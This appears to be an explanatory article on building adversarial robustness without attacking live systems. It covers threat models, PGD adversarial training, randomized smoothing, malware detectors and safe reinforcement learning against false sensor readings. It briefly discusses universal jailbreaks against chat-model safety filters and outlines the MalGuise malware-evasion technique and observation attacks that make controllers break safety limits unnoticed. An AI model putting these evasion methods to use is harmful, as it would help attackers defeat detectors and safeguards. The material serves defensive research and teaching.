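# Building robustness without exposing the deployed system to real attacks

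## Why a live system is not attacked for training, and what is used instead

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning system to keep working correctly while somebody tries to make it fail. The direct way to build it is to attack the system, record what goes wrong and train on the record. For a self-driving car, that would mean repeatedly deceiving the cameras of a moving vehicle on a real road, and the useful recordings would be those in which the car ran a stop sign or left its lane. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) observe in *Towards Robust and Safe Reinforcement Learning with Benign Off-policy Data* that such an attack can cause a catastrophic accident, whereas data from undisturbed driving are much easier to get. According to Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, staging dangerous traffic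 in quantity is also impractical because of safety, cost and legal constraints.

The obstacle is that the system is live, meaning that real users or the physical world depend on that copy of the model or machine. Real hardware can still be tested when nobody depends on it. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested real cars on the roof of a parking structure with no other people or vehicles present. A chat model cannot cause a collision, but a successful attack on its public version gives somebody the forbidden answer and shows the attacker where the weak point is.

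Developers therefore train on records of normal operation, simulations, and artificial attacks on copies of the system or its data. How well each of these substitutes works depends on the attack it replaces.

### Models, policies and attacks

In machine learning, a model is a function with numerical parameters that training has adjusted to fit examples. An image classifier takes a photograph and returns a label, while a language model takes text and returns more text. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that a controller uses to choose an action from what it observes. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) writes it as π(a | s), the probability of each action a in the state s. In reinforcement learning, the policy acts, receives a numerical reward and changes to collect more of it.

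An attacker can target a model while it is in use or while it is still learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), uses the term evasion for attacks during use, in which the attacker alters an input so that the trained model gets it wrong. In poisoning, the attacker inserts or changes training examples before the model learns from them. A backdoor attack combines the two by planting a pattern in the training data and later showing the finished model the same pattern to trigger the error. Attacks during use are the main concern here, but poisoning threatens any defender who trains on whatever attackers send in.

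Interference with a controller can affect its observations or its actions. An observation attack falsifies what the controller senses without changing the true state of the world. An action perturbation changes the action after the controller has chosen it, as when a motor is weak. The usual attack on a language model is a jailbreak, an input with which a user gets the model to produce content it should refuse.

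### Describing the attacker

No system withstands everything, so a claim of robustness needs a threat model, which specifies the attackers the system is meant to withstand. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defence, because without one a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. They divide it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. It helps to split capabilities further into access, the number of tries and the set of changes the attacker can make.

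How often an attack must succeed depends on its goal. Wang and colleagues found that commercial cars commonly keep a detected road sign in memory until they have passed it. A sticker meant to hide a real stop sign must therefore work at every moment when the camera might detect the sign, while a poster that fakes a sign needs to work only once.

An attacker's knowledge of the model ranges from white-box, where the attacker has the whole model, including its parameters, to black-box, where the attacker can only use it and observe its outputs. Anything between is called grey-box. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a rule security engineers call Kerckhoffs' principle. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) lists a query budget, the maximum number of queries an attacker may send, alongside limits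 on time and computing. The budget need not be large. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box attacks on classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

The perturbation set contains all the changes the threat model allows. For images, researchers usually take every input x′ that lies within a small distance ε of the true input x. Under one common measure of distance, this means that no pixel may change by more than ε. Carlini and colleagues then give robustness an exact meaning, as the expected worst-case loss:

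E [ max L(f(x′), y) ], where the maximum runs over every x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε.

Here f is the model, y the correct answer, L a measure of how wrong the model is, and D the distance. E is an average over ordinary inputs, but the maximum inside it is taken over the attacker's choices. Random testing estimates that maximum poorly. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure, while an attacker who searches for one may find it directly. Defenders usually cannot compute the maximum exactly, so they search too and report the worst failure they find.

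Two cases recur below. The driving case uses the formal setup of Liu and colleagues, though they worked with simple simulated robots, including a car and a drone. The chat case follows *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

| | Driving controller with falsified sensors | Chat model with a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Make the vehicle break a safety limit, such as a boundary or a top speed | Get detailed, correct weapons information on most questions in a field |
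| Knowledge | The policy, and its estimates of future safety violations | What the public interface reveals, plus anything published about the filter |
| Access | The readings that reach the controller | The text of the user's messages |
| Number of tries | A new false reading at every time step | As many conversations as time and accounts permit |
| Perturbation set | Any reading within ε of the true one | Any text |

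The driving attacker in the table knows a great deal but is allowed to change only a little. Wang and colleagues assume nearly the reverse. Their attacker knows neither the architecture nor the parameters of the car's sign reader, so he designs a sticker against a publicly available model and hopes that it also works on the car. Both are reasonable threat models for road vehicles, but success against one is little evidence of success against the other. Carlini and colleagues doubt that real attackers have much financial motive to harm self-driving cars. They still see a use for worst-case analysis, since a car that withstands a determined adversary should also withstand harmful conditions that arise by chance.

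The filter in the chat case is a pair of classifiers, one for the user's messages and one for the model's answers. Sharma and colleagues worry mainly about non-experts, who cannot check a chemical procedure and need help with many steps. They therefore need a universal jailbreak, one that works reliably across most requests in a field. There is no natural ε for this attacker, because translating a request into another language changes every word but keeps the meaning. The threat model has since changed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later filter that evaluates each answer in the context of its conversation, to catch answers that an attacker has had the model disguise. Sharma and colleagues publish their overall approach but withhold certain details for security, which is in slight tension with Kerckhoffs' principle.

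Attack "success" needs careful interpretation. Anthropic noted in 2026 that the field has no agreed framework for grading jailbreak severity, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing attack success rates across different threat models or objectives.

### What stands in for a live attack

A clean log records normal operation, when nobody is attacking the system. It contains real roads, sensor noise and traffic, and collecting it adds no danger, but it contains few difficult situations and no attacks. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs at the robotaxi company Waymo for rare, difficult situations. Their automatic search kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%, and human reviewers then removed some 70% of that, leaving roughly 0.03% of the total. The remaining situations are construction zones,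 cut-ins and furniture on the road, which make driving difficult but are not attacks. A log also cannot show what would have happened if the driver had acted differently.

Simulation fills that last gap, since a simulated car can crash as often as its trainers like. Accidents are so rare in natural driving that generating dangerous scenarios in a simulator has become standard practice, according to *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026). The same paper adds that the scenarios must be survivable, because a policy learns little from an unavoidable crash. A simulator is also less useful the less it resembles the real world. *CriticalScenes* (2026) notes that synthetic environments differ from real driving data in both appearance and behaviour, which matters most for systems that steer directly from camera images. Rebuilding recorded scenes and then altering them reduces the difference in appearance.

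A synthetic perturbation is a change that the defender deliberately makes to an input, an action or an internal signal to imitate an attack. It requires neither an accident nor a simulator. For example, the defender can alter some pixels in a logged image and keep the correct label. Adversarial training searches a set of allowed perturbations for the worst one it can find, trains the model on it, and repeats the search as the model changes. The method's weakness is that the defender has to choose the set. Carlini and colleagues call the usual ε-limited set highly limited and a poor match for real threats. They still defend using it, arguing that a model that fails within this small set will almost certainly fail against a more realistic attacker.

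Developers often combine the three. Seyam and colleagues started from a public driving log and asked how another car would have to move to make a particular driving model crash. The model plans from video. Rendering one scene takes about 1.4 hours on a graphics processor, and each attack needs about sixty renders. So they built a faster stand-in by joining a frozen copy of the model's planning component to a small adapter that takes an overhead map of the scene instead of images. They used this stand-in to search for collisions, looked for an escape route from each, and discarded the 15% of attacks that had none. They rendered only the final 50 scenes and trained the model on them, mixed with ordinary driving.

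After training, the collision rate in a simulated crash test fell from 28.0% to 12.2% for the model SparseDrive and from 37.5% to 19.2% for DiffusionDrive. The copy leaves out perception, which seems fair here because DiffusionDrive had detected the other car in 95.9% of its collisions, but the method therefore does nothing about falsified sensors. The gain was also smaller when the scenes had been built against a different model. When the team trained DiffusionDrive on the scenes built against SparseDrive, its collision rate fell by only 6.7 percentage points instead of 18.3.

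### What "offline" can mean

Offline and online learning carry quite different risks. Levine and colleagues define offline reinforcement learning as training on a dataset collected once, with no interaction until training is over. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data* (Panaganti, Xu and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that uses a fixed dataset to look for the policy with the best worst-case performance across a set of possible environments.

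Off-policy learning is similar but less restrictive, since it can reuse data that earlier or different policies gathered and may also keep gathering more. SAFER, a method by Liu and colleagues, is off-policy. Each round begins by running the current policy without attacks and storing the resulting data. The attacks are only computed changes to the stored readings. The machine is never attacked, but a half-trained policy is driving it, which would call for separate precautions on a real vehicle.

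Another option is to train under actual attack, in a simulator or on a copy. Papers commonly call this "online", which is misleading. In the papers discussed here, the word means that the learner gathers data as it trains, and it does not imply that a live system was attacked. Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, train a policy for simulated legged robots on clean data, then disturb its motor commands during what they call online fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues compare SAFER with a rival that collects attacked data "online", also entirely in simulation.

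### The order of work

The work begins with the threat model because it determines which source of data can help. A log of good driving may be enough to practise against small sensor errors, but it contains no example of a car forcing its way into the lane. After training, people test the system by attacking a copy. Anthropic's bug bounty, for instance, offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak against a system the company had not yet released. Anthropic's 2025 report on the safeguards for its more capable models follows much the same sequence, from threat model to safeguards plan, red-teaming (attacks made with the owner's permission to find weaknesses) and pre-release tests, and ends with a judgement on whether all of this is sufficient.

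The hard part for the defender is judging whether the system's resistance to imitated attacks will carry over to those of real adversaries, who choose their methods without regard to the threat model. If it will not, attacks on the live system might supply what the substitutes lack, and the defender must then decide whether collecting them is worth the risk to users, to the training data and to the secrecy of the system's weak points.

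## Hardening a classifier with synthetic perturbations

An image classifier is the easiest system to harden without a live attack because the defender needs only clean, labelled images and a copy of the model. They can use the copy to compute how each small change to an image affects the model's error, then use those results to create attacks to train on. Most of the research uses two public collections. CIFAR-10 has small photographs in ten categories, such as ships and frogs, and ImageNet has larger photographs, usually in 1,000 categories.

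### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for parameters, written θ, that make the average error on the training examples small. Adversarial training puts an attacker inside that average. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the problem as

min over θ of E [ max L(f_θ(x′), y) ], where the maximum runs over every x′ within ε of x.

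The expression after "min" is the worst-case loss that Carlini and colleagues use to define robustness, and the defender looks for the parameters that minimize it. The label y stays fixed because the defender assumes that a change smaller than ε cannot turn an image of a ship into an image of a frog. If the defender actually found the maximum loss and training brought it close to zero, almost no allowed change would fool the model, whatever method the attacker used to look for one.

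Suppose a classifier with two inputs computes the score x₁ − 2x₂, so its weights are (1, −2), and outputs "yes" when the score is positive. For a point whose correct answer is "yes", the score is also the margin, which is how far an attacker must lower the score to change the answer. If the attacker can move each input by at most ε = 0.1, the best attack lowers x₁ by 0.1 and raises x₂ by 0.1, which reduces the margin by 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. In general, the largest possible reduction for a linear classifier is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. The point (0.65, 0.2) has a margin of 0.25, so the attack moves it to (0.55, 0.3), where the score is −0.05 and the answer changes to "no". The point (0.9, 0.2) has a margin of 0.5, so it still has a margin of 0.2 after the attack and is classified correctly.

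If each input instead moved up or down by 0.1 at random, only one of the four combinations would flip the answer at the first point. The chance of picking the worst combination falls as the number of inputs grows. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the score when they all move it in the same direction.

### Projected gradient descent

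For a linear classifier, the attacker can determine the best attack from the signs of the weights. In a neural network, the effect of one pixel depends on the others, so the best direction changes with the image. At any given image, the attacker can compute the gradient, which measures, for each pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel's value increases.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses the gradient once and moves every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. On the linear classifier this finds the exact maximum. On a network it amounts to assuming that the loss is a flat slope all the way to the edge of the allowed set. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, checks the slope as it goes:

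1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
3. Move every pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, put it back at the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times.

In symbols, one step of the search is x′ ← Π( x′ + α · sign(∇L(f_θ(x′), y)) ), where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the image and Π is the projection. For CIFAR-10, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use ε = 8/255, or eight of the 255 increments between black and full brightness, and take ten steps of 2/255 each. The defender then updates the parameters on the altered images with their original labels, draws the next batch and starts the search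 again. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that, with the search, each round of training takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

PGD finds a local maximum of the loss, but the allowed set may contain a higher one. Mądry and colleagues looked for higher maxima by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended far apart but at nearly the same loss, with no outliers. The team conjectured from this that no attack using gradients alone would do much better than PGD, so a network robust to PGD would be robust to all such attacks. They acknowledged that an isolated higher maximum could still exist.

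The conjecture has held up fairly well for networks trained this way. The usual test today is AutoAttack, a fixed package of four attacks that includes refined versions of PGD. Bartoldson and colleagues note that accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack tends to be only about one percentage point higher than under the whole package. Mądry and colleagues' networks were still far from secure. Their best CIFAR-10 network classified 46% of attacked images correctly.

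### Why stored and weak attacks mislead

The search has to run inside the training loop, against the model's current parameters, even though repeating it at every step takes a lot of computation. Attacking the model once and adding the saved images to the training set takes less, but those images are the worst cases only for the model as it was when the search ran. For example, training on them might shift the linear classifier's weights from (1, −2) to (2, 1). The saved attack, which lowers x₁ by 0.1 and raises x₂ by 0.1, would then reduce the margin by 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 instead of 0.3. A defender who tested only that attack would think the damage had fallen by two thirds, but a fresh search would lower both inputs and still reduce the margin by 0.3. The classifier has become resistant to one particular change without improving in the worst case. Language-model defences trained on a fixed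 list of attacks have the same problem.

The search for perturbations during training can also be too weak. One-step attacks take little compute, but training on them sometimes leads to catastrophic overfitting, in which the network becomes nearly immune to the one-step attack and loses its resistance to longer searches. The training loss does not reveal this failure. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that the strongest fast set-up known to its authors collapsed in about half of its runs. With an added guard that monitors training for the collapse, all four runs survived and averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, ahead of the published fast methods. A multi-step method still did better, but used several times as much compute.

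Weak attacks also make a defence look more robust than it is at test time. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), the same CIFAR-10 network classifies about 60% of images correctly under a one-step attack and less than 50% under AutoAttack. The gap is larger for some defences because they leave the network with uninformative gradients. Gradient-based attacks then fail, although harmful changes still exist nearby and a different kind of search can find them. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that the creators of AutoAttack re-tested more than 50 defended models and found many whose developers had overstated robust accuracy by over ten percentage points.

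### Randomized smoothing

Results like these show only that a particular search failed to find an attack. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) offers a proof of robustness that requires no attack search. The method runs any classifier f on many copies of an image, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g returns the answer f gives most often on these copies. An attacker who shifts the image slightly also shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, which cannot overturn a lopsided vote.

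The theorem makes this exact. Let p be the probability that f gives the winning answer on a noisy copy, with p above one half. Then g's answer cannot change under any perturbation whose length is less than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the certified radius is about 0.64. Length means ℓ2 length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1. A change of length 1.0 can turn one pixel value from black to full brightness, or change 1,000 pixel values by eight levels each.

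The proof identifies the most fragile classifier among all those that give the winning answer with probability p. This is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the attacker's shift. A shift of length d lowers its winning probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). With the numbers above, a shift of 0.5 lowers the probability from 0.90 to about 0.61, which is still a majority, and a shift of 0.64 lowers it to one half. Every other classifier with the same p does at least as well, so the bound holds for a neural network even if nobody understands how it works. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be certified from p alone. When there are more than two classes and the runner-up's probability is known to be small, a slightly longer formula gives a larger radius.

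On ImageNet, the method produced a classifier whose answers were correct and provably stable within a radius of 0.5 on 49% of test images. This measure, called certified accuracy, was 37% at radius 1.0 and 12% at radius 3.0. More noise increases the radius but lowers accuracy on unattacked images. The classifier built for radius 0.5 was right on 67% of those images, and the one built for radius 3.0 on only 44%.

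The certificate covers only changes of small ℓ2 length, and many plausible attacks are longer. Changing every value in a 224 × 224 colour image by 4/255, a standard allowance in ImageNet research, gives an ℓ2 length of about 6.1, or twelve times the radius of 0.5. A rotated image or a sticker on an object will often fall outside the radius too. Within the radius, the theorem guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so a wrong answer stays wrong. The defender can't compute p exactly for a neural network and has to estimate it by sampling, which requires many runs of the model for each image and makes the guarantee very probable instead of certain. The guarantee also applies only to g, so a developer who deploys f alone to save computing time loses the guarantee.

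### How far image robustness has come

Robustness has improved since 2017, but slowly. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected the 186 adversarially trained models listed on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores defences with AutoAttack. The most robust CIFAR-10 model correctly classifies 75.28% of attacked images and 93.6% of clean ones. On ImageNet, where the leaderboard limits the attacker to changes half as large, the 30 listed models average 46.69% accuracy under attack. The newest entries date from 2024. The 2026 results near 50% quoted above come from comparisons of training methods on smaller CIFAR-10 networks and did not set records.

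Making a model robust lowers its accuracy on ordinary images. Bunzel complains that papers seldom report by how much, because they leave out the accuracy of a normally trained model. The robust CIFAR-10 models score on average 7.6 points lower on ordinary images than normally trained models of the same or a similar design. The gap is 8.5 points on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, a version with 100 categories. About half of these comparisons use a related design because nobody has published a figure for the exact one. The comparisons that use the exact design show gaps between 4 and 14 points.

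Whether robustness is worth the lost accuracy on clean images depends on how often attacks come. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model classifies 99.5% of clean images correctly, 5.9 percentage points more than the most robust model, but it would get almost no images right under a full-strength attack. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the ordinary model makes fewer mistakes overall as long as attackers alter less than about 7% of the images. Mistakes caused by attackers usually do more harm than accidental ones, so the real threshold is lower, though still above zero.

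Generated images account for part of the recent progress. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and adversarial training benefits from many more. Bartoldson and colleagues used generative models to produce 300 million more and attacked these with PGD during training. Their best network reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with the previous record of 71%. The quality of the generated images also mattered, since images closer to real photographs gave a lower loss for the same amount of computing.

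They also fitted curves to many such training runs and predicted that accuracy on attacked images would plateau near 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Reaching human performance with present methods would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which they equate to about 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end graphics processors. In a small test, people also classified about 90% of the attacked images correctly. The other tenth no longer fitted their labels. For example, one image labelled "horse" no longer looked like a horse. The min-max objective assumes that this cannot happen within ε, but even this small perturbation set includes changes that should not count as attacks.

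### Attack types absent from training

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues built the ImageNet-UA benchmark to measure robustness to perturbations not used in training (*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, 2019, revised 2023). Its eight core attacks include warping the image, overlaying coloured polygons, adding snowflakes and drawing rings like wood grain. Each attack uses PGD to adjust the settings of its effect, such as the brightness of individual snowflakes, rather than to adjust pixels freely. Defenders may not train on any of the eight. The percentages below are accuracies, with ε = 4/255 for the pixel attack.

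| Model | Clean images | Pixel attack | Average over eight unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| ResNet-50, trained on pixel attacks up to 8/255 | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 |
| ResNet-50, trained on attacks limited by ℓ2 length | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 |
| ConvNeXt-base, trained on pixel attacks up to 4/255 | 76.1 | 58.0 | 22.3 |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, no adversarial training | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 |

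ConvNeXt-base keeps 58.0% accuracy against the type of attack it trained on but averages 22.3% against the others, ranging from 47.9% against the wood-grain attack to 2.5% against the coloured polygons. Some robustness transfers, since the adversarially trained ResNet-50s beat the ordinary one by a clear margin. But the best average in the table belongs to DINOv2, a large general-purpose vision model with no adversarial training, which does badly against the pixel attack. A defender who chose a model by its score on pixel attacks would therefore miss the one that does best on average against the other attacks.

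Training harder against the familiar attack can even make a classifier less robust to unforeseen ones. In an earlier version of the same paper, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained a series of networks on pixel attacks of increasing size. They scored each network relative to what direct training against the test attack achieves, so the scores are not accuracies. When the training limit rose from 4 to 16 brightness levels, the score against pixel attacks rose from 72.1 to 89.1, but the score against unforeseen attacks fell from 42.3 to 37.5. At 32 levels, the score against unforeseen attacks was 31.8.

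Later studies in other fields help show how far this robustness extends. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) trained a spam filter on messages with inserted characters. Against five other attacks of the same general class, the filter came within 2.3 points of one trained on every attack in the study. Against homoglyphs, which are look-alike letters from other alphabets, the training raised accuracy from 41.3% to 79.7%, still 19.8 points short of the fully trained filter. Inserted characters and homoglyphs look much alike to a reader, but the model treats a homoglyph as a different symbol from the letter it replaces.

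The gap grows when an attack is new rather than a disguised version of a known one. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) tested network intrusion detectors on slightly altered versions of known attacks and on whole families of attack held out of training. Detection was higher on the altered known attacks than on the held-out families, by 23.5 percentage points for a random forest (a classifier made of many decision trees) and by 71.8 points for a transformer. Researchers are widening their test suites in response. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), for instance, evaluates image models on 23 kinds of perturbation across six datasets. But researchers still choose which perturbations a wider suite includes, and the suite helps most when those perturbations resemble what attackers do.

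### Feature-space and problem-space attacks

With digital images, the attacker changes the same numbers that the model reads, but with programs, messages and network traffic, the model reads numbers computed from what the attacker changes. A malware detector, for example, may work from a list of features computed from a file. A feature-space attack alters those features directly, which is quick because PGD applies, but there may be no working program that has the altered features. A problem-space attack alters the file itself, which must still run and do its damage afterwards.

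MalGuise, a problem-space attack on Windows malware detectors, illustrates the work involved. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) describes how the attack picks a function call in the program and redirects it to a new section at the end of the file. That section contains the original call, surrounded by instructions that do nothing, and then a jump back. The program behaves as before, but its control-flow graph changes. A tree search tries combinations of these detours, queries the detector after each one and keeps those that lower the malware score.

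Searches like this are slow and specific to one kind of file, so defenders would prefer to train on feature-space examples, which are quick to generate. Dyrmishi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether such training protects against realistic attacks, which they define as those whose output remains a valid input and still serves the attacker's purpose. They hardened classifiers of text, botnet traffic and malware with the faster, unrealistic attacks, then measured robust accuracy against realistic ones.

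How much training on synthetic perturbations helped depended on the task. On one botnet dataset, it raised robust accuracy from 0 to 100%. On film reviews, robust accuracy rose from 12.2% to 19.6%, about half the gain from training on a realistic attack, which reached 27.5%. On malware, it rose only from 76.3% to 76.8%, compared with 95.2% after realistic training.

The 27.5% figure for film reviews comes from a fairly demanding test, because Dyrmishi and colleagues trained on one attack, TextFooler, and tested against another, PWWS. Both replace words with near-synonyms, but they choose the words differently.

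To explain the pattern, the team compared how the two kinds of attack move the same input in the model's representation. Direction is whether the synthetic attack moves the input the same way as the realistic one, and aggressiveness is how hard the attack pushes. In the two-input classifier, if the synthetic attack only lowers x₁ and the realistic attack only raises x₂, they move the input at right angles, and training on the first does not train the model to rely less on x₂. If the synthetic attack moves x₂ but stops as soon as the answer flips, its examples lie just across the boundary. Training on them shifts the boundary only a little, and a realistic attack that pushes further still crosses it.

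This also explains why Dyrmishi and colleagues found no benefit in text and malware from giving the defender four times as many easily generated examples. The extra examples came from the same attack, so they had the same direction and strength as the earlier ones. They filled in a region the model already handled and did not cover others.

Differences in model and training method complicate the comparison between the botnet success and the malware failure. The botnet detector was a neural network trained throughout on newly generated attacks. The malware detector was a random forest that the team retrained once on stored examples, which is a weak way to train. This weakness cannot easily explain the gap between 76.8% and 95.2%, since the realistic examples were also used in only one retraining. It remains unclear how well unrealistic attacks would have hardened the malware detector if new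 ones had been generated throughout training.

Li and colleagues ran something close to that experiment. Their detector is a neural network that its owners update regularly as malware changes. Without a defence, PGD on the features fooled it every time, while MalGuise succeeded in 13% of attempts. Running PGD afresh on every batch during training cut PGD's success rate to as little as 3.2% but gave no protection against MalGuise. Training on files that MalGuise had altered cut MalGuise's success rate to 5.1% but left the detector fully open to PGD. So in malware the mismatch persists even when the defender trains properly. Although PGD looked far more dangerous, it was the wrong attack to train on for a defender worried about altered files. The MalGuise-trained detector's weakness to PGD may matter less in practice, because an attacker who has to deliver a working program cannot set its features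 at will.

Li and colleagues saved computation by generating the MalGuise files in advance, against the undefended detector, because the attack is too slow to repeat for every batch. The defence still worked, even though this goes against the rule about stored attacks. Altering only the recent malware in the training set was enough. When they also altered the older samples, the attack's success rate fell a little further, to 3.2%, but training took almost 77 times as long and the detector missed far more ordinary malware.

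Researchers wrote all of these realistic attacks. TextFooler, PWWS and MalGuise are better stand-ins for real attackers than PGD because they work under constraints that PGD lacks, but no spammer or botnet operator took part in either study. The 100% robustness on botnet traffic was measured against a published program, and a real botnet operator could change the traffic in ways that program does not.

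### A check to run before trusting a synthetic attack

A defender can check which of these situations they are in with fairly little work. Realistic attacks take a lot of work mainly because training requires many examples, but the check needs only a few hundred, all made on a copy of the system.

1. Write down what an attacker has to preserve, for instance that the file still runs or that the message still makes its offer. Then use the best available problem-space attack to produce valid examples that fool the copy, and set half of them aside.
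2. Run the cheap attack on the same starting inputs. For each input, compare the two displacements in the model's internal representation, or in its features if it has none. The cosine of the angle between them is near 1 if they point the same way and near 0 if they are unrelated. Compare also how confident the model is in its wrong answer after each attack.
3. If the directions broadly agree and the cheap attack pushes at least as hard, train on it, with the search inside the loop. If they do not agree, producing more of the same examples is unlikely to help, and the money is better spent on a different attack.
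4. Attack the hardened copy afresh with the realistic method, starting from the inputs set aside. The old examples will not do, because they were the worst cases for a model that no longer exists.
5. Train a second copy on the other half of the realistic examples and put it through the same test. The difference between the two copies estimates what the cheap attack leaves uncovered.

A few hundred examples are enough to detect a gap as large as the 18 points in malware, but too few to establish a difference of one or two points. It also helps to test the hardened copy with a second realistic attack that works by a different mechanism, as the homoglyphs did for the spam filter. If the copy resists the first attack but not the second, its robustness is specific to one tool, and an attacker could evade it by using another.

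## Training a controller from clean logs to withstand false sensor readings

An image classifier learns from correctly labelled images, but nobody has labelled the right steering angle for every moment of a drive. A controller's mistakes also carry over into later steps, because a bad angle now changes where the car will be a second later, while a classifier's mistake on one image does not affect the next. To harden a controller without attacking it, the defender has to work out from records of normal operation how much harm a false reading would do, including harm that appears only several steps later.

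### Rewards, safety costs and false readings

Researchers usually describe a controller's task as a Markov decision process. At each time step the machine is in a state s and the policy chooses an action a. The machine then moves to a new state s′, with probabilities that depend only on s and a, and the policy receives a reward r. A constrained Markov decision process adds a safety cost c, which the designer keeps separate from the reward. In one of the tasks that Liu and colleagues use, called Run, a simulated robot earns reward for moving fast along a track. It incurs a cost of 1 for every time step it spends outside the boundaries and another 1 for every step above a speed limit. The aim is to

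maximize V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ κ.

V_r and V_c are the expected total reward and cost of following policy π, and κ is the highest total cost the designer will accept. Both totals weight a reward or cost t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later ones count for less.

The separate cost matters because the most rewarding behaviour is often unsafe. For example, a robot can cover more ground by ignoring the speed limit. Liu and colleagues call a policy "tempting" if it earns more reward than the best safe policy. Any such policy must break the cost limit, because no safe policy can earn more than the best one.

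An observation attacker replaces the true state s with a false reading s̃ within ε of it. Suppose a controller turns a car back whenever the measured distance to the boundary is less than 0.50 metres, and the car is 0.48 metres away. With ε = 0.05 metres, the attacker can raise the reading to 0.53 metres, so the car drives on.

Liu and colleagues use two such attackers. The maximum-cost attacker picks the reading that leads to the most future cost, and the maximum-reward attacker picks the one that leads to the most future reward. The second is harder to notice because it pushes the policy towards unsafe behaviour that earns high reward. Against an undefended policy for a simulated four-legged robot, it raised the reward per episode from 687 to 728 and the cost from 0.85 to 164.65. An operator who monitored only task performance would have thought the robot had improved. Reinforcement learning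 research usually assumes that attackers try to lower the reward, but such attacks do little damage to safety.

Both attackers know the policy and its estimates of future reward and cost. This assumption favours the attackers, but it may only slightly overstate the threat. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) shows that recordings of a controller's safe behaviour, plus practice in a similar environment, can be enough for an attacker to make it violate its limits without knowing its internal workings.

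### How SAFER trains

Each round of SAFER, Liu and colleagues' off-policy method, has five steps:

1. Run the current policy without attacks and add the record to a store of earlier runs.
2. Use the store to estimate the future reward and cost of each action.
3. In each stored state, give more weight to actions with high reward and low cost.
4. For each stored state, compute the false reading that would lead the current policy to the most costly action.
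5. Train the policy to choose the reweighted actions both when it sees the true state and when it sees the false reading, without letting it change much in one round.

The estimates in step 2 are two functions, Q_r(s, a) and Q_c(s, a). They give the total future reward and cost if the machine takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. A neural network learns each of them from the Bellman equation, which says that the value of an action now equals its immediate reward plus γ times the value of the next action:

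Q_r(s, a) = r + γ Q_r(s′, a′), on average over s′ and a′.

The equation for Q_c replaces r with c. Each stored step provides s, a, s′, r and c, and the current policy provides a′. Old runs therefore remain useful after the policy changes.

Step 3 looks for the action probabilities q that earn the most reward while keeping the expected cost below κ and staying close to the current policy. Closeness here means a low Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The best q has a simple form:

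q(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) · exp( (Q_r(s, a) − λ Q_c(s, a)) / η ).

λ sets how much reward one unit of cost cancels out, and η controls how strongly the policy favours the better actions. Solving a small convex optimization problem gives both values, so the designer doesn't choose them. The optimization raises λ if the expected cost is too high and raises η if q has moved too far from the old policy.

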